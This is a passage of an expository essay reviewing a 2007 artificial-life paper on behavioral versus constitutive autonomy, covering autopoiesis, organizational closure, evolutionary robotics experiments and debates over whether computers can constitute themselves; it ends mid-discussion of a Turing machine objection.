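# "Autonomy: a review and a reappraisal" (2007) by Tom Froese, Nathaniel Virgo and Eduardo Izquierdo

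## What the paper is and the question it asked

In *Autonomy: a review and a reappraisal* (2007), a short conference paper, Tom Froese, Nathaniel Virgo and Eduardo Izquierdo asked what researchers in artificial life mean when they call a system autonomous. These researchers build programs, robots and chemical systems to understand living ones. The paper argued that they used the word in two senses. Behavioral autonomy concerns how a system behaves without people steering it, and constitutive autonomy concerns how a system makes and maintains itself. Researchers who use the first sense tend to play down the difference between a robot and an animal, while those who use the second tend to treat it as absolute. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo thought this disagreement would disappear once everyone distinguished the two senses.

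Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo all worked at the University of Sussex, which issued "Autonomy: a review and a reappraisal" in June 2007 as Cognitive Science Research Paper (CSRP) 591. The paper also appeared on pages 455 to 464 of *Advances in Artificial Life* (Springer, 2007), the proceedings of the 9th European Conference on Artificial Life (ECAL), held in Lisbon that September. They made modest claims for so short a text, offering it as a "first step" towards clarifying the concept of autonomy. They thank, among others, the participants of a workshop on modelling autonomy held that March in San Sebastián, where a group led by Alvaro Moreno had long worked on the autonomy of organisms.

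### Why a definition mattered

Froese and colleagues begin from two goals of artificial life, which are to build autonomous agents and to learn from building them what mechanisms produce autonomy in general. The Chilean biologist Francisco Varela, whose ideas run through the whole paper, had explained why a science might work this way. In *Patterns of Life*, Varela (1997) wrote that physics tests its theories mainly by prediction, whereas artificial life, like artificial intelligence, can also test a theory by constructing what it describes.

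Testing an idea by building something works only if the builders can recognize what they set out to build, and Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo found no agreement on what "autonomy" meant. Engineers and roboticists often called a machine autonomous when it could manage a task by itself. Others in artificial life used the word for self-organizing systems, in which order arises from the interaction of the parts. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman used "autonomous agent" to mean a life cycle that performs thermodynamic work, while Varela's school used autonomy to mean the way a living thing constitutes its identity. Mathematicians call a dynamical system autonomous when its equations do not depend on time. This meaning is unrelated to the others, but it can easily confuse people in a field that relies on such equations.

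Most of these uses share the idea of self-governance, which is also what the word's Greek roots mean (*auto*, self, and *nomos*, law). That idea is too general to measure anything with. Froese and colleagues wanted to know whether the systems of their day were more autonomous than those at the first ECAL, what challenges remained, and whether the field's methods suited those challenges. The answer to the first question depends on which sense of autonomy is meant. Suppose a robot from 2007 can cross a cluttered room that its 1991 predecessor could not. This is progress in the engineers' sense, but it may not be in the sense that concerns self-constitution, since neither robot had any part in making itself.

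*Robotics, philosophy and the problems of autonomy* (2007), a chapter published the same summer, also describes this gap. It traces how roboticists came to use "autonomy" as a technical term for performing tasks independently, which is far from what philosophers mean by the word.

### The programme of 1991 and what became of it

The comparison with the first ECAL mattered because autonomy was that meeting's subject. Varela and Paul Bourgine organized it in Paris in 1991. In their introduction to the proceedings, which Froese and Di Paolo (2008) quote at length in *Can evolutionary robotics generate simulation models of autopoiesis?*, they called autonomy "the emblematic quality which needs to be unfolded into clear and practical concepts". They meant living creatures' capacity to assert their own existence and to bring forth a world that is significant to them. They also warned the new field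 against a "fascination with technological wizardry without direction". In describing the proceedings, *Toward a Practice of Autonomous Systems* (1992), the publisher gave the bluntest statement of the underlying hypothesis, that the core of intelligence is the same thing as the capacity for living.

Varela returned to the theme in 1993, in the keynote for the second ECAL in Brussels, which became *Patterns of Life*. Varela held that a satisfactory account of organisms was within reach if biologists stopped forgetting autonomy. On this view, an organism is fundamentally a process that constitutes an identity. "Identity" here means a unity or coherence that a process maintains over time, not a personality or a sense of self.

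According to Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo, research mostly moved away from the original vision over the years, and "autonomous robotics" became a label for almost any method of making artificial agents that act in an environment. A small group kept modelling the organization of cells, but it made little progress compared with the researchers who were explaining how simple artificial agents behave. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo credit the behavioral research with real insight into adaptive behavior, and they expected its mathematical tools to help with the study of living organization as well.

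This story of a lost programme calls for some caution, because it comes from people who wanted the programme back and because roboticists were in Paris from the start. *Toward a Practice of Autonomous Systems* includes Rodney Brooks on "Artificial Life and Real Robots", Leslie Pack Kaelbling on an adaptable mobile robot, and Rolf Pfeifer and Paul Verschure on a way of designing autonomous agents. The engineers' sense of "autonomy" was therefore present at the founding alongside Varela's, and the balance between the two shifted afterwards.

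Many researchers came to favor evolutionary robotics, which evolves robot controllers instead of designing them by hand. The experimenter generates a population of candidate controllers, commonly small artificial neural networks with random settings, and has each one control a robot or a simulated body. A scoring rule grades the resulting behavior, for instance by how close the robot gets to a light. The best candidates produce the next generation, with small random mutations, and the cycle repeats until a controller performs well. The method appeals to scientists because the winning controller may work in a way that nobody had thought of, and they can then take it apart to see how. But the experimenter still decides in advance what counts as an individual and what counts as success.

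### Autopoiesis

The research on living organization rests on a concept that Varela and his teacher Humberto Maturana developed in Chile in the early 1970s. They wanted to know what distinguishes a living system from a complicated nonliving one. As Beer explains in *A Factory that Makes Itself*, scientists usually answer this question by listing either the ingredients of living things, the molecules and their reactions, or their typical activities, such as metabolism, growth, self-replication and evolution. Maturana and Varela thought that both kinds of list missed the point. They looked for how the processes of a living thing are organized, and they called this organization autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-production.

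An autopoietic system, in the wording that Varela used in 1997 and that Froese and colleagues adopt, is a network of processes that produce components (and also destroy them). The components have to meet two conditions:

1. They continuously regenerate the network that produces them.
2. They constitute the system as a distinguishable unity in the domain in which they exist.

A bacterium, for example, meets both conditions. Its metabolism, a web of chemical reactions, turns nutrients into the cell's own materials, including the molecules that assemble into its membrane. The membrane lets nutrients through and holds back most of what the cell has made. Without it, the enzymes and half-finished products would drift into the surrounding water, the reactions would gradually stop, and nothing would renew the membrane. The cell meets the first condition because its metabolism and membrane sustain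 each other in this way. It meets the second because, by building the membrane, it separates itself from its surroundings without a biologist having to draw the line. The cell's matter is constantly replaced, but the pattern of production stays the same. If a disturbance breaks that pattern, the cell no longer exists, even if all its molecules are still there.

In 1974, Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe used a computer simulation to try to produce the same circle from much simpler ingredients. Substrate particles and a few catalysts move at random over a two-dimensional grid. Catalysts turn substrate into links, which bond into chains and eventually decay. Substrate passes easily through a chain, links hardly ever do, and catalysts cannot. A chain can form spontaneously and close into a loop. Substrate then keeps seeping in, a catalyst inside keeps turning it into links, and most of the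 links stay there. When part of the loop decays, these loose links can fill the gap. This repair results from what can and cannot pass through the loop, as no rule in the program specifies it.

Varela deliberately left reproduction out of the definition. He argued that something must already exist as a unit before it can make another of its kind, so identity comes logically before reproduction, whatever the order of events in the history of life. By this standard, a bacterium that never divides is alive, but a virus is not, because the host cell makes its coat and genetic material.

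A car plant fails for a different reason, namely that it produces cars rather than car plants. Maturana and Varela call systems that produce something other than themselves "allopoietic". Whitaker (1998), in *Encyclopaedia Autopoietica*, collects the passages in which they add that an observer sets the boundaries of such a system by deciding what counts as its input and output. The same concern about boundaries set by an observer shaped the six-step test for autopoiesis that Varela, Maturana and Uribe published with their simulation. The first three steps establish that there is a unit with a boundary, that it has components, and that their properties account for what happens in it. The fourth checks whether the components at the boundary form it through their own interactions. If they do not, the person applying the test has drawn the boundary, and the system fails. The fifth step requires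 the system to produce the components of its boundary, and the sixth requires it to produce all its other components.

### Organizational closure

By the end of the 1970s Varela had decided that autopoiesis was too narrow to cover autonomy in general. Autopoiesis concerns the production of components, and all the clear cases have a boundary in physical space or something like it, such as the grid of the simulation. An animal society or a human institution also appears to maintain an identity through its own workings, but it has no membrane, and its workings are hard to describe as the production of components.

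For such cases, Varela proposed a more general condition, organizational closure, in *Principles of Biological Autonomy* (1979). The processes of an organizationally closed system form a network and "recursively depend on each other", so that each needs others in the network both to arise and to be carried out. Together they also constitute the system as a unity recognizable in the domain where the processes exist. Varela's Closure Thesis is that every autonomous system is organizationally closed.

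The second condition is nearly the same as the one he had used for autopoiesis. The first now refers to processes that depend on one another instead of components that a network produces. Froese and colleagues describe the result as essentially the definition of autopoiesis without the implication of physical synthesis and destruction. The new definition still covers living cells, but it also covers other systems.

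Closure here means that each process in the network needs others in the network in order to exist. It doesn't mean that the system is sealed off from its surroundings. A cell eats and excretes, and would die if it stopped. Closure also requires more than a feedback loop. A thermostat and a heater influence each other in a circle, but both would still exist if someone disconnected them, and a factory made them. The confusion is common enough that Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026) analyze it at length in *Genealogies of organizational closure*. They find that the concept is still central to theories of autonomy and of the relation between life and mind, but that it has many variants (operational, semantic and metabolic closure, closure of constraints, and more), which researchers regularly confuse with feedback, self-organization or ordinary biochemical cycles.

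The nervous system is probably the most promising candidate outside the cell. Froese and Di Paolo take the argument from Xabier Barandiaran and Alvaro Moreno. Metabolism builds neurons and keeps them alive, but barely interferes with their moment-to-moment activity. That activity, together with the loop from the brain through the body's movements and back through the senses, might form a domain of its own, in which patterns sustain one another much as reactions do in a cell. Someone would still have to show, case by case, that actual patterns of neural activity meet Varela's two conditions.

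The case for societies is less secure. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann applied autopoiesis to social systems, but Whitaker complains that Luhmann never explained what the key constituents of such a system were, so nobody could check the claim against Maturana and Varela's criteria. Organizational closure removes one obstacle, since a society no longer has to produce its own components or have a physical boundary. But one still has to name the processes, show that each depends on the others for its existence, and say in what domain the whole is a distinct unit. Most of this can be shown for a cell by pointing to its chemistry and membrane, whereas anyone who calls an institution autonomous in Varela's sense has to argue for it.

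## Two meanings of autonomy and the attempt to join them

### The case for judging by behavior

Researchers who think of autonomy as behavioral ask whether a system can interact with its environment in a stable or flexible way. The system's origin matters little to them, so the term can apply to an organism, which makes itself, or to a robot whose designer decided what it was and what it was for. Froese and colleagues divide these researchers into three groups.

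One group uses "autonomy" to mean freedom from human intervention. The loosest version of this usage includes even a remotely controlled Mars explorer, but more often it means that a robot can run without continuous human help. Froese and colleagues take a version from Brooks's *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), in which a robot is autonomous if it has no tether and carries its power supply and computers on board. Brooks recounts that well-known earlier robots such as Shakey fell short of this standard. They depended on computers elsewhere and were very slow, even in specially prepared spaces where almost nothing moved. Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano, who wrote a textbook on evolutionary robotics, objected that a robot without a tether is hardly autonomous if it simply follows a script that its builder wrote in full. Rolf Pfeifer set a stricter requirement, that agents work "without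 human intervention, supervision, or instruction", but all organisms and many artificial agents meet even this almost trivially.

A second group ties autonomy to goals. Beer applied the term to any embodied system designed to satisfy internal or external goals by its own actions during long-term interaction with its environment. Nolfi and Floreano expected autonomous systems to devise their own goals. Froese and colleagues warn that "goal" is usually a loose metaphor here, and cite the computer scientist Stan Franklin, who wrote that a human and a thermostat share one overriding concern, "what to do next".

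Franklin and Graesser's *Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?* defines an autonomous agent more carefully, as a system that is part of an environment, senses it, and acts on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda and in a way that affects what it senses later. A payroll program doesn't qualify, because its output doesn't normally change its later input and it stops after each run. A thermostat and a bacterium both qualify. So, just barely, does an imaginary agent whose only drive is to do whatever George tells it, since consulting George is its own agenda. Franklin and Graesser concede that the class is probably too large to be useful without further restrictions.

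The remaining group cares about robust and flexible behavior. The roboticist Tim Smithers wrote in 1992 that autonomous systems carry out particular tasks in real environments "reliably and robustly". This view was largely a response to older robots, which planned in detail and failed when something unexpected happened. In *Autonomy in Robots and Other Agents* (1997), Smithers complained that researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence used "autonomous" so loosely that other words could make every distinction better. Smithers now wanted robots that make their own laws and don't merely regulate themselves. The reason was still practical, since a robot among people will often meet situations it has never experienced. So Smithers, one of the leading examples of the behavioral view, had come to want a kind of autonomy much closer to Varela's.

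The best argument for the behavioral approach is that it lets researchers study animals and machines with the same tools. Someone who wants to know how insects and robots keep their course in a crosswind can run experiments on both without first defining life. The weakness is that so many systems count as autonomous. Froese and colleagues worry that the concept becomes meaningless if it excludes almost nothing.

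Popa (2020), in *Artificial Life and ‘Nature’s Purposes’*, doubts that the shared tools are as useful as they look. Behavioral approaches assume that organisms and artificial agents differ only in degree, and Popa argues that, if so, the same kind of explanation should work for both. Biologists can explain what a behavior is for by its evolutionary history, but a synthetic life form has no such history, and its goals come from what its makers wanted. Popa's example is the xenobot, a cluster of frog cells built to do jobs such as moving objects. Researchers assembled it by hand, following a design evolved on a computer.

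This is a fair warning against reading purposes into machines, but it is about where a behavior came from, while behavioral autonomy is about what a system can do now. If chemists built an exact copy of a bacterium from scratch, it would swim towards food just as well as the original, despite having no evolutionary history.

### The case for judging by organization

The rival tradition starts from the living cell. For Maturana, Varela and their successors, a system is autonomous because its own processes make it what it is, through autopoiesis or the more general condition of organizational closure.

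The constitutive definition of autonomy gives the "self" in "self-governance" a definite meaning. A cell produces its own boundary, whereas engineers who call a robot self-governing have already decided which parts belong to it. The definition is also precise enough to test, for example with the six steps that Varela, Maturana and Uribe published.

It can also exclude cases that might seem autonomous. In *The autonomy of biological individuals and artificial models*, Moreno, Etxeberria and Umerez (2008) deny that candle flames, tornadoes and whirlpools are autonomous, even though a flame recovers from a small puff of air as its temperature rises again and the upward flow of air resumes. Starting from Maturana and Varela's description of autonomy as the active maintenance of an organization, they argue that a flame merely reacts to disturbances, while a cell can act selectively on its surroundings.

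According to Froese and colleagues, another advantage of this tradition is that it could reveal the conditions in which autonomous systems arise spontaneously. Some of its researchers simulate self-producing systems, and since the early 1990s others have tried to make simple cell-like systems in the laboratory. Evolutionary robotics can't easily reveal those conditions, because the experimenter specifies the individual in advance.

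They mainly object that the criterion applies to hardly anything except organisms, so most research in artificial life would contribute nothing to understanding autonomy in general. This objection is about usefulness, and the obvious reply for Varela is that a definition should exclude robots if they don't constitute themselves.

Moreno and colleagues raise the more damaging problem that Varela gave almost the same circular definition for the cell, whose processes produce chemicals, and the nervous system, whose processes produce patterns of sensing and movement. We can't tell from these definitions what different structures a cell and a brain need, or how evolution got from one to the other. Moreno and colleagues also object that the tradition treats an organism's actions on its environment as a side effect of self-production, although the organism may need those actions to survive.

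### Two dimensions instead of one definition

Froese and colleagues want to keep both senses of the word. They propose to treat autonomy as a continuum with two dimensions, behavioral and constitutive, and both dimensions as aspects of one thing, life. They mention a possible third dimension, whether a system has to be physical or could exist inside a simulation, but leave it aside.

For the idea of a continuum they draw on the philosopher Margaret Boden. Boden (1993), in *Autonomy and Artificiality*, was trying to reconcile two intuitions. According to one, an agent loses autonomy when its surroundings dictate its behavior, as when an ant's winding path simply follows from the obstacles in its way. According to the other, an agent that follows a plan laid down in advance is a mere puppet. Boden replied that autonomy is "not an all-or-nothing property", because control over behavior varies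 in several respects:

- how much inner mechanisms, shaped by the agent's history, come between the environment and the response;
- how far those mechanisms arose within the agent instead of coming from outside;
- how far the agent can reflect on them or modify them.

Everything on Boden's list concerns the control of behavior, so it probably does not cover both of the dimensions that Froese and colleagues distinguish, though they think it does. Boden illustrates self-generated behavior with flocking. In a well-known simulation, artificial birds follow three rules about their neighbors and form a flock that divides around obstacles and re-forms, though none of the rules is about flocks. The birds generate a new pattern of behavior without producing any of their own parts. So Boden gives good reasons to think that behavioral autonomy comes in degrees, but says little about whether self-constitution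 does.

Even for behavior, a scale needs clearer terms than "stable" and "flexible". Froese and colleagues hoped to get them from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how a system's state changes over time. An attractor is a state or repeating pattern that a system settles into when it starts nearby. Scott Kelso, who studies coordination in brains and behavior, proposed to measure stability by how long a system takes to return to an attractor after a disturbance. In the simplest case, a disturbance of initial size *x*₀ shrinks as *x*₀*e*^(−*t*/*τ*), where *t* is the time since the disturbance and *τ* is the relaxation time, so a smaller *τ* means a faster recovery. If someone shoves two walking robots, and one regains its gait in a second while the other takes four, the first robot's gait is more stable.

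Flexibility requires several attractors and a way to switch between them. Kelso hypothesized that systems switch through instability. For example, as the battery of a robot heading for a light runs down, the light-seeking pattern may become unstable at some level of charge. The robot will then settle into another pattern, such as looking for its charger.

Researchers can calculate these quantities for simulated agents, and Froese and colleagues cite work in evolutionary robotics on the dynamics behind stable and flexible behavior. But the quantities don't yet measure autonomy, since even a marble at the bottom of a bowl returns to rest quickly after a push. Stability and flexibility can also conflict, because a system may not easily leave a pattern that recovers from every disturbance. And relaxation times don't indicate whether a system generates its own goals, which is the vaguest of the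 behavioral criteria.

### Whether self-constitution comes in degrees

The constitutive dimension has a more basic problem. Varela wrote in 1979, "Either a system is an autopoietic system or it is not", and added that there could be no intermediate systems. Froese and colleagues accept this for autopoiesis, strictly speaking, and think it seems to hold for Varela's broader class of autonomous systems too. But then self-constitution seems to be all-or-nothing, and it's hard to see how it can be one dimension of a continuum.

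They suggest several solutions. Mark Bickhard calls a system autonomous if it actively contributes to its own persistence, in ways that can differ in kind and degree. As Vernon, Lowe and colleagues (2015) explain in *Embodied cognition and circular causality*, Bickhard distinguishes systems that only help to maintain the conditions they need from systems that can also switch between ways of doing so as their circumstances change. A candle flame fits the weaker description because its heat melts more wax and draws in more air. A bacterium that keeps swimming while food becomes more plentiful, and changes direction otherwise, fits the stronger one. This provides a scale, but it gives the flame a little autonomy, which Moreno and colleagues explicitly refuse to do.

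Xabier Barandiaran and Alvaro Moreno suggest looking at constraints, which channel processes in the way that a membrane limits where molecules can go. In a self-organizing system, the activity of the parts generates at least one constraint on the whole. Barandiaran and Moreno see autonomy as an open-ended process in which a system generates more and more constraints. A scale based on the number of constraints needs a rule for counting them, because a membrane with a thousand identical pores might impose one constraint or a thousand.

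Barry McMullin, who studies computer models of autopoiesis, made the last suggestion, which is to rank systems by how demanding their organization is, from negative feedback to homeostasis to autopoiesis. A thermostat uses negative feedback to detect and correct departures from the set temperature. Homeostasis keeps a system's internal conditions, such as body temperature or blood sugar, within bounds. Maturana and Varela described an autopoietic system as a homeostatic one that keeps its own organization constant, so the steps are clearly related. They also lead from the technological use of "autonomy" to the biological one. However, a ranking doesn't show how far apart the ranks are, and Varela said that the final step could not be gradual. Froese and colleagues acknowledge that the terms and their relationships need more precise definitions before this ranking can measure autonomy.

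A simpler solution is to treat constitutive autonomy as a condition that a system either meets or doesn't, while allowing the systems that meet it to differ in degree. Every number is either positive or not, for example, but some positive numbers are larger than others. Vernon and colleagues depict autonomy this way in a diagram based on the 2007 paper. One axis represents behavioral autonomy, meaning how far a system works without human help and sets its own goals, and the other represents constitutive autonomy. Systems that lack the necessary organization, such as organizational closure, have no constitutive autonomy and fall in a white region at the bottom. Systems above that region differ in how much they contribute to maintaining their own autonomy.

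This is the most convincing proposal because it doesn't require rejecting what Varela wrote. Varela denied that a system could be half autopoietic, which is compatible with differences among fully autopoietic systems.

It is still unclear what should make one system more autonomous than another once both are above the threshold. One candidate is the ability to modify oneself, but Moreno and colleagues point out that many single-celled organisms repair and reshape themselves better than complex animals do, so they would count as more autonomous. Moreno and colleagues prefer to look at the range of interactions an organism controls and the layers of regulation behind them. On this view, autonomy can grow when separate systems merge under common control, as happened when simpler cells combined into the first complex ones, and it also grew among vertebrates as their brains came to regulate their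 metabolism. This seems a better measure, but it largely tracks an organism's power over its environment, which sounds like behavioral autonomy again.

### A thermostat, a robot and a bacterium

The placements of three familiar systems below are only an illustration of the scheme, and neither Froese and colleagues nor Vernon and colleagues rate these systems. One is Herbert, a robot built at MIT in the 1980s. Connell writes in *A Colony Architecture for an Artificial Creature* that its only goal was to collect empty soda cans and bring them back. It worked in an ordinary office with people moving around, using more than 40 behaviors that ran on 24 processors.

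| System | Behavioral autonomy | Constitutive autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Low: it corrects one variable, and somebody else chooses the target | None |
| Herbert | Much higher: it finds and fetches cans in a changing office, for a purpose that its builders chose | None |
| Bacterium | Hard to rank against Herbert: it has fewer skills but needs no human help | Above the threshold |

Herbert is far ahead of the thermostat in behavior. The two are level in self-constitution, because people made both. The bacterium is clearly above them on the constitutive axis, but it is less clear whether its behavior is more autonomous than Herbert's. Herbert could locate an object across a room, pick it up and carry it home, which no bacterium can do. But bacteria feed themselves and have survived for billions of years without human help. The ranking depends on how much independence from people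 should count relative to range of skills, and the two-dimensional scheme has no rule for weighing them.

Two bacteria might be identical except that a mutation prevents one from swimming. Both produce themselves, so both are above the threshold. The one that swims can also seek out sugar instead of waiting for it to drift past. It contributes more to its own maintenance, so it should be higher on the constitutive axis. But swimming is a behavior, so it should also be further along the behavioral axis. The two axes are therefore not independent, at least for living things.

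### Life as the link between the two

One would expect this overlap if both kinds of autonomy are aspects of life. Froese and colleagues support this idea with Varela's view that organisms are processes that constitute an identity. Varela added that this identity provides the point of reference for the organism's interactions.

Moreno and colleagues use the example of a cell pumping ions to show how closely production and interaction can depend on each other. A cell has to pump ions across its membrane to avoid an osmotic crisis, in which the balance of water between the cell and its surroundings fails. Pumping is an exchange with the environment, and it takes work because the cell moves the ions against their direction of flow. The cell can do this work only because it already has the necessary chain of internal reactions, and those reactions would not last long without the pumping. Moreno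 and Etxeberria (2005), in *Agency in Natural and Artificial Systems*, even call the distinction between self-construction and activity in the environment entirely conceptual for the most basic living systems, since these systems sense and move by means of their metabolism.

Barandiaran (2003), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Behaviour*, defined a behavioral kind of autonomy in which an agent keeps its essential variables within viable limits by adjusting how it interacts with its environment. In animals with nervous systems, the processes that make these adjustments are partly separate from the metabolism that builds the body. If Barandiaran is right, the two dimensions of autonomy are much easier to separate in a dog than in a bacterium, and no single formula is likely to describe how they are related in both.

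Researchers who model behavior usually avoid this problem by taking the agent's existence for granted. Beer, for instance, represented everything that could destroy an agent as a viability constraint on its behavior, and then studied only the behavior. Froese and colleagues comment that such an agent is constitutively autonomous "by definition only". Beer admitted that separating behavior from constitution was somewhat artificial, but considered it a reasonable provisional step while biology lacked a good theory of how organisms are organized. Moreno and colleagues found that most models in the field covered interaction and neglected constitution, and that the relatively few models of constitution tended to ignore interaction.

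Froese and colleagues don't claim to have closed this gap. They offer no measure of autonomy on either dimension, and they say that a formal account of how the two are related would first need a more precise definition of behavioral autonomy in living systems. Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy: an information theoretic perspective*, made a tentative attempt at a measure soon afterwards, and noted how surprisingly rare such attempts were. Their first version uses a quantity from information theory:

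*I*(*S*ₜ ; *S*ₜ₊₁ | history of the environment)

Here *S*ₜ is the state of the system at time *t*. The formula measures how much information the system's present state provides about its next state, beyond what the history of the environment provides. A weather vane that turns instantly with the wind scores zero, because its direction can be worked out from the wind alone. A system whose next state depends on its internal state scores higher. But to calculate the score, a researcher must first decide where the system ends and its environment begins, and a theory of constitutive autonomy is supposed to explain how a system comes to have that boundary.

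## The argument that most artificial agents do not constitute themselves

Froese and colleagues thought it safe to say that artificial agents had become more autonomous in their behavior since 1991. Self-constitution was another matter, and here they drew a stark conclusion from Varela's definition. The argument has two premises:

1. An autonomous system is one that constitutes itself.
2. Robots do not constitute themselves, and neither do most other artificial agents, if any do.

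It follows that no robot of 2007 was autonomous, and that few if any other artificial agents were. The 1974 paper by Varela, Maturana and Uribe supports the second premise, as it counts systems as non-autonomous when "their realization and permanence as unities is not related to their operation".

A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, is assembled in a factory and will stay intact in a cupboard for a year without cleaning anything. But the 1974 wording is too strong if taken literally. A cleaner that detects a staircase and turns back is helping to keep itself intact, so its permanence depends partly on its operation. The premise is easier to defend as the claim about production that nothing the cleaner does makes its parts, replaces them or determines which parts belong to it.

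Froese and colleagues also make their conclusion conditional, saying it follows "if we accept" that autonomy is self-constitution. A roboticist who uses "autonomous" as Brooks did can agree that robots don't make themselves and still call them autonomous.

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, applies similar reasoning to large language models. Organisms manufacture themselves, and their most basic goal, to go on existing, comes from that activity, whereas an algorithm's goals come from the people who supply its instructions, data and objectives. The second premise seems to fit language models, since running one neither creates nor preserves the stored numbers that make it up. Jaeger also concludes that artificial general intelligence is extremely unlikely within the current approach to AI. The argument about self-constitution does not support that forecast,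 because it concerns how a system comes to exist, and a system made entirely by people could still outperform them.

### Simulated and chemical self-production

Froese and colleagues leave open the possibility of self-constituting machines. They cite Varela's view that, if his account of living systems was right, people could make such systems "at will", and that whether anyone should want to was an ethical question. They also describe two lines of research aimed at making such systems.

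Research on artificial systems that constitute themselves follows two lines. One uses simulations and began with the 1974 model of particles and catalysts on a grid, more than a decade before the first artificial life workshop. Froese and Di Paolo mention later versions in which the simulated cell moves by itself or exists in three dimensions. The other line tries to build minimal cells from real chemicals. This avoids the question of whether anything inside a computer really produces anything, but it has its own difficulties. Froese and colleagues expected the two lines to inform each other as simulations became realistic enough to compare with laboratory results.

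Froese and colleagues cite several researchers who held that computational entities could not be autopoietic, even in principle. One of them was Varela, who had helped write the first simulation of autopoiesis.

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen made the best-known formal argument. He described organisms as metabolism-repair, or (M,R), systems, which make whatever makes their components. Enzymes drive the reactions in a cell, for example, and the cell makes the enzymes. Rosen argued that no machine could have this kind of closure. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) recounts how Letelier, Marín and Mpodozis later showed that autopoietic systems are a special case of (M,R) systems, and concludes that no purely computational process can achieve organizational closure. One of its reasons is that a physical process only counts as a computation because an observer interprets it as one. *Towards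 Autopoietic Computing* (2010) had already used the formal argument to defend autopoiesis, arguing that if computer models failed to achieve closure, this was due to the limits of computation rather than a flaw in the concept.

But the formal argument is disputed. Estrada (2018) notes in *Conscious Enactive Computation* that Matteo Mossio and colleagues expressed an organizationally closed system in the lambda calculus, a formal language with the same computing power as a Turing machine. They saw no problem in principle with simulating closure.

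Even if they are right, a simulation of closure may not itself be closed. *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?* (Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands, 2026) distinguishes between a system that a computation can describe and a system that is a computer. Its example is the Watt governor, a mechanical device that regulates a steam engine. An engineer can calculate how the governor will behave, but the governor isn't calculating anything. By the same reasoning, a program could simulate every reaction in a cell without producing any of the cell's molecules.

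Whether the links in the 1974 simulation really produce one another depends on whether a simulated grid counts as a domain in which things exist. Varela's definition requires a system to form a unit "in the domain in which they exist" but doesn't specify which domains qualify. *The Minary Primitive of Computational Autopoiesis* (2026) allows computational domains. It classes most traditional computation as producing something other than itself, but proposes a basic computational unit that is supposed to be autopoietic. To qualify, a machine must continuously regenerate its own structure while responding to its environment. This test is easier to pass than Varela's because it doesn't explicitly require the machine to mark itself off as a unit.

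### Evolving a system without defining it first

Evolutionary robotics seems a hopeless way to look for self-constitution, because the experimenter has to define the individuals before an evolutionary algorithm can score and copy them.

Moreno's group in San Sebastián also objected that the building blocks of a simulation are inert, unlike molecules, which react by themselves and can combine to produce new kinds of activity. The designer therefore always has to put in more complexity than the system generates. Froese and Di Paolo accept that this rules out evolving a metabolism, but reply that patterns of neural activity might constitute themselves without building material parts.

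To avoid the problem of predefined individuals, Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo propose that experimenters stop treating the things they evolve as agents. Instead, they would evolve components that interact in some interesting way, then check whether a self-constituting system has formed among them. The experimenters don't define that system in advance and can't assume that it exists.

Froese and Di Paolo tried this out on a simulation they had originally built to study social interaction. Two identical components, each 40 units wide, move left or right along an endless line. They face each other, so one's left is the other's right. Each has a single sensor, which switches on when their centers are less than 20 units apart but does not detect the other's speed or direction. Random noise disturbs both sensing and movement.

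A network of three nodes controls each component. The activation *y*ᵢ of node *i* changes according to

*τ*ᵢ d*y*ᵢ/d*t* = −*y*ᵢ + Σⱼ *w*ⱼᵢ*z*ⱼ + *S I*ᵢ

Here *z*ⱼ is the output of node *j*, a number between 0 and 1, and *w*ⱼᵢ is the strength of its connection to node *i*. The time constant *τ*ᵢ sets how slowly the node reacts. *I*ᵢ is 1 when the sensor is on and 0 when it is off, and *S* scales the sensor's effect. One node drives movement to the left, another to the right, and the third only influences the other two.

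The algorithm kept a population of 40 solutions. It repeatedly picked two at random and replaced the worse one with a slightly mutated copy of the better one. It ran for 5,000 generations of 40 comparisons each. A solution scored well if the two components were in contact far from where they had started. A rule such as "always move left" would fail because it would send the two components in opposite directions.

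The successful components found each other, settled on a direction and traveled together, repeatedly moving in and out of contact. When a component loses contact, its network moves towards a resting state that slows the component down, so the two meet again. Contact shifts the resting state to one that speeds the component up, so they separate. The joint movement continues only because the network never reaches either state.

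Froese and Di Paolo then tested whether the two components formed one system. They recorded one component's movements during a successful run, then restarted the run from the same position with the recording in place of the live component. After some initial contact, coordination broke down, and the two passed each other and moved in opposite directions for the rest of the trial. The joint movement therefore requires each component to respond to the other, because the right movements do not produce coordination if they come at the wrong moments.

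This is good evidence of mutual dependence, but weaker evidence of organizational closure. Nothing in the model produces the components, so Froese and Di Paolo count the back-and-forth movements as the processes. Each movement exists only because of the other, which appears to satisfy Varela's first condition, that the processes depend on one another. But a heater switches on and off only because of its thermostat, and the thermostat's switching depends on the heater. If patterns of movement count as processes, ordinary feedback seems to meet the condition too.

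Froese and Di Paolo judged that the model failed the second condition, that the processes form a recognizable unit in their domain. They weren't sure what Varela had meant by either the unit or the domain, but the line contains only the two components, so the pair as a whole has nothing to interact with or distinguish itself from. It was also unclear whether traveling along the line affected the pair's survival as a unit. They suggested adding other objects to the environment, so that the pair's behavior could affect whether it held together.

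The Artificial Life XI conference rejected the work both as a paper and as an abstract, and Sussex issued it as a research report in December 2008. The work weakens the objection to evolutionary robotics, since the experimenter need not define the system of interest in advance, but it produced no example of a self-constituting system.

### The Turing machine objection

In work that appeared online in 2017, Mario Villalobos and Joe Dewhurst challenged the argument by asking whether an ordinary computer might already meet enactivism's conditions for autonomy. Enactivism is the approach in cognitive science that grew out of Varela's work and roots mind in the self-maintenance of living beings. Enactivists require an autonomous system to be closed, self-determining and precarious.

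Villalobos and Dewhurst's test case was a physical Turing machine, a simple computer with a head that moves along a tape, reads the symbol at its current position, and may write a new one, following a fixed table of rules. Enactivists usually regard computers as open systems, which take in symbols at one end and put them out at the other. Villalobos and Dewhurst compared two ways of installing a thermostat. If the temperature sensor is in one house and the radiator in another, the system has an input and an output. If both are in the same house, the radiator warms the air, the air affects the sensor, and the sensor controls the radiator, in a loop with no natural beginning or end. A standard Turing machine reads and writes on the same tape, so what it writes now can affect what it reads later. It is therefore closed in the same way as the thermostat in a single house.

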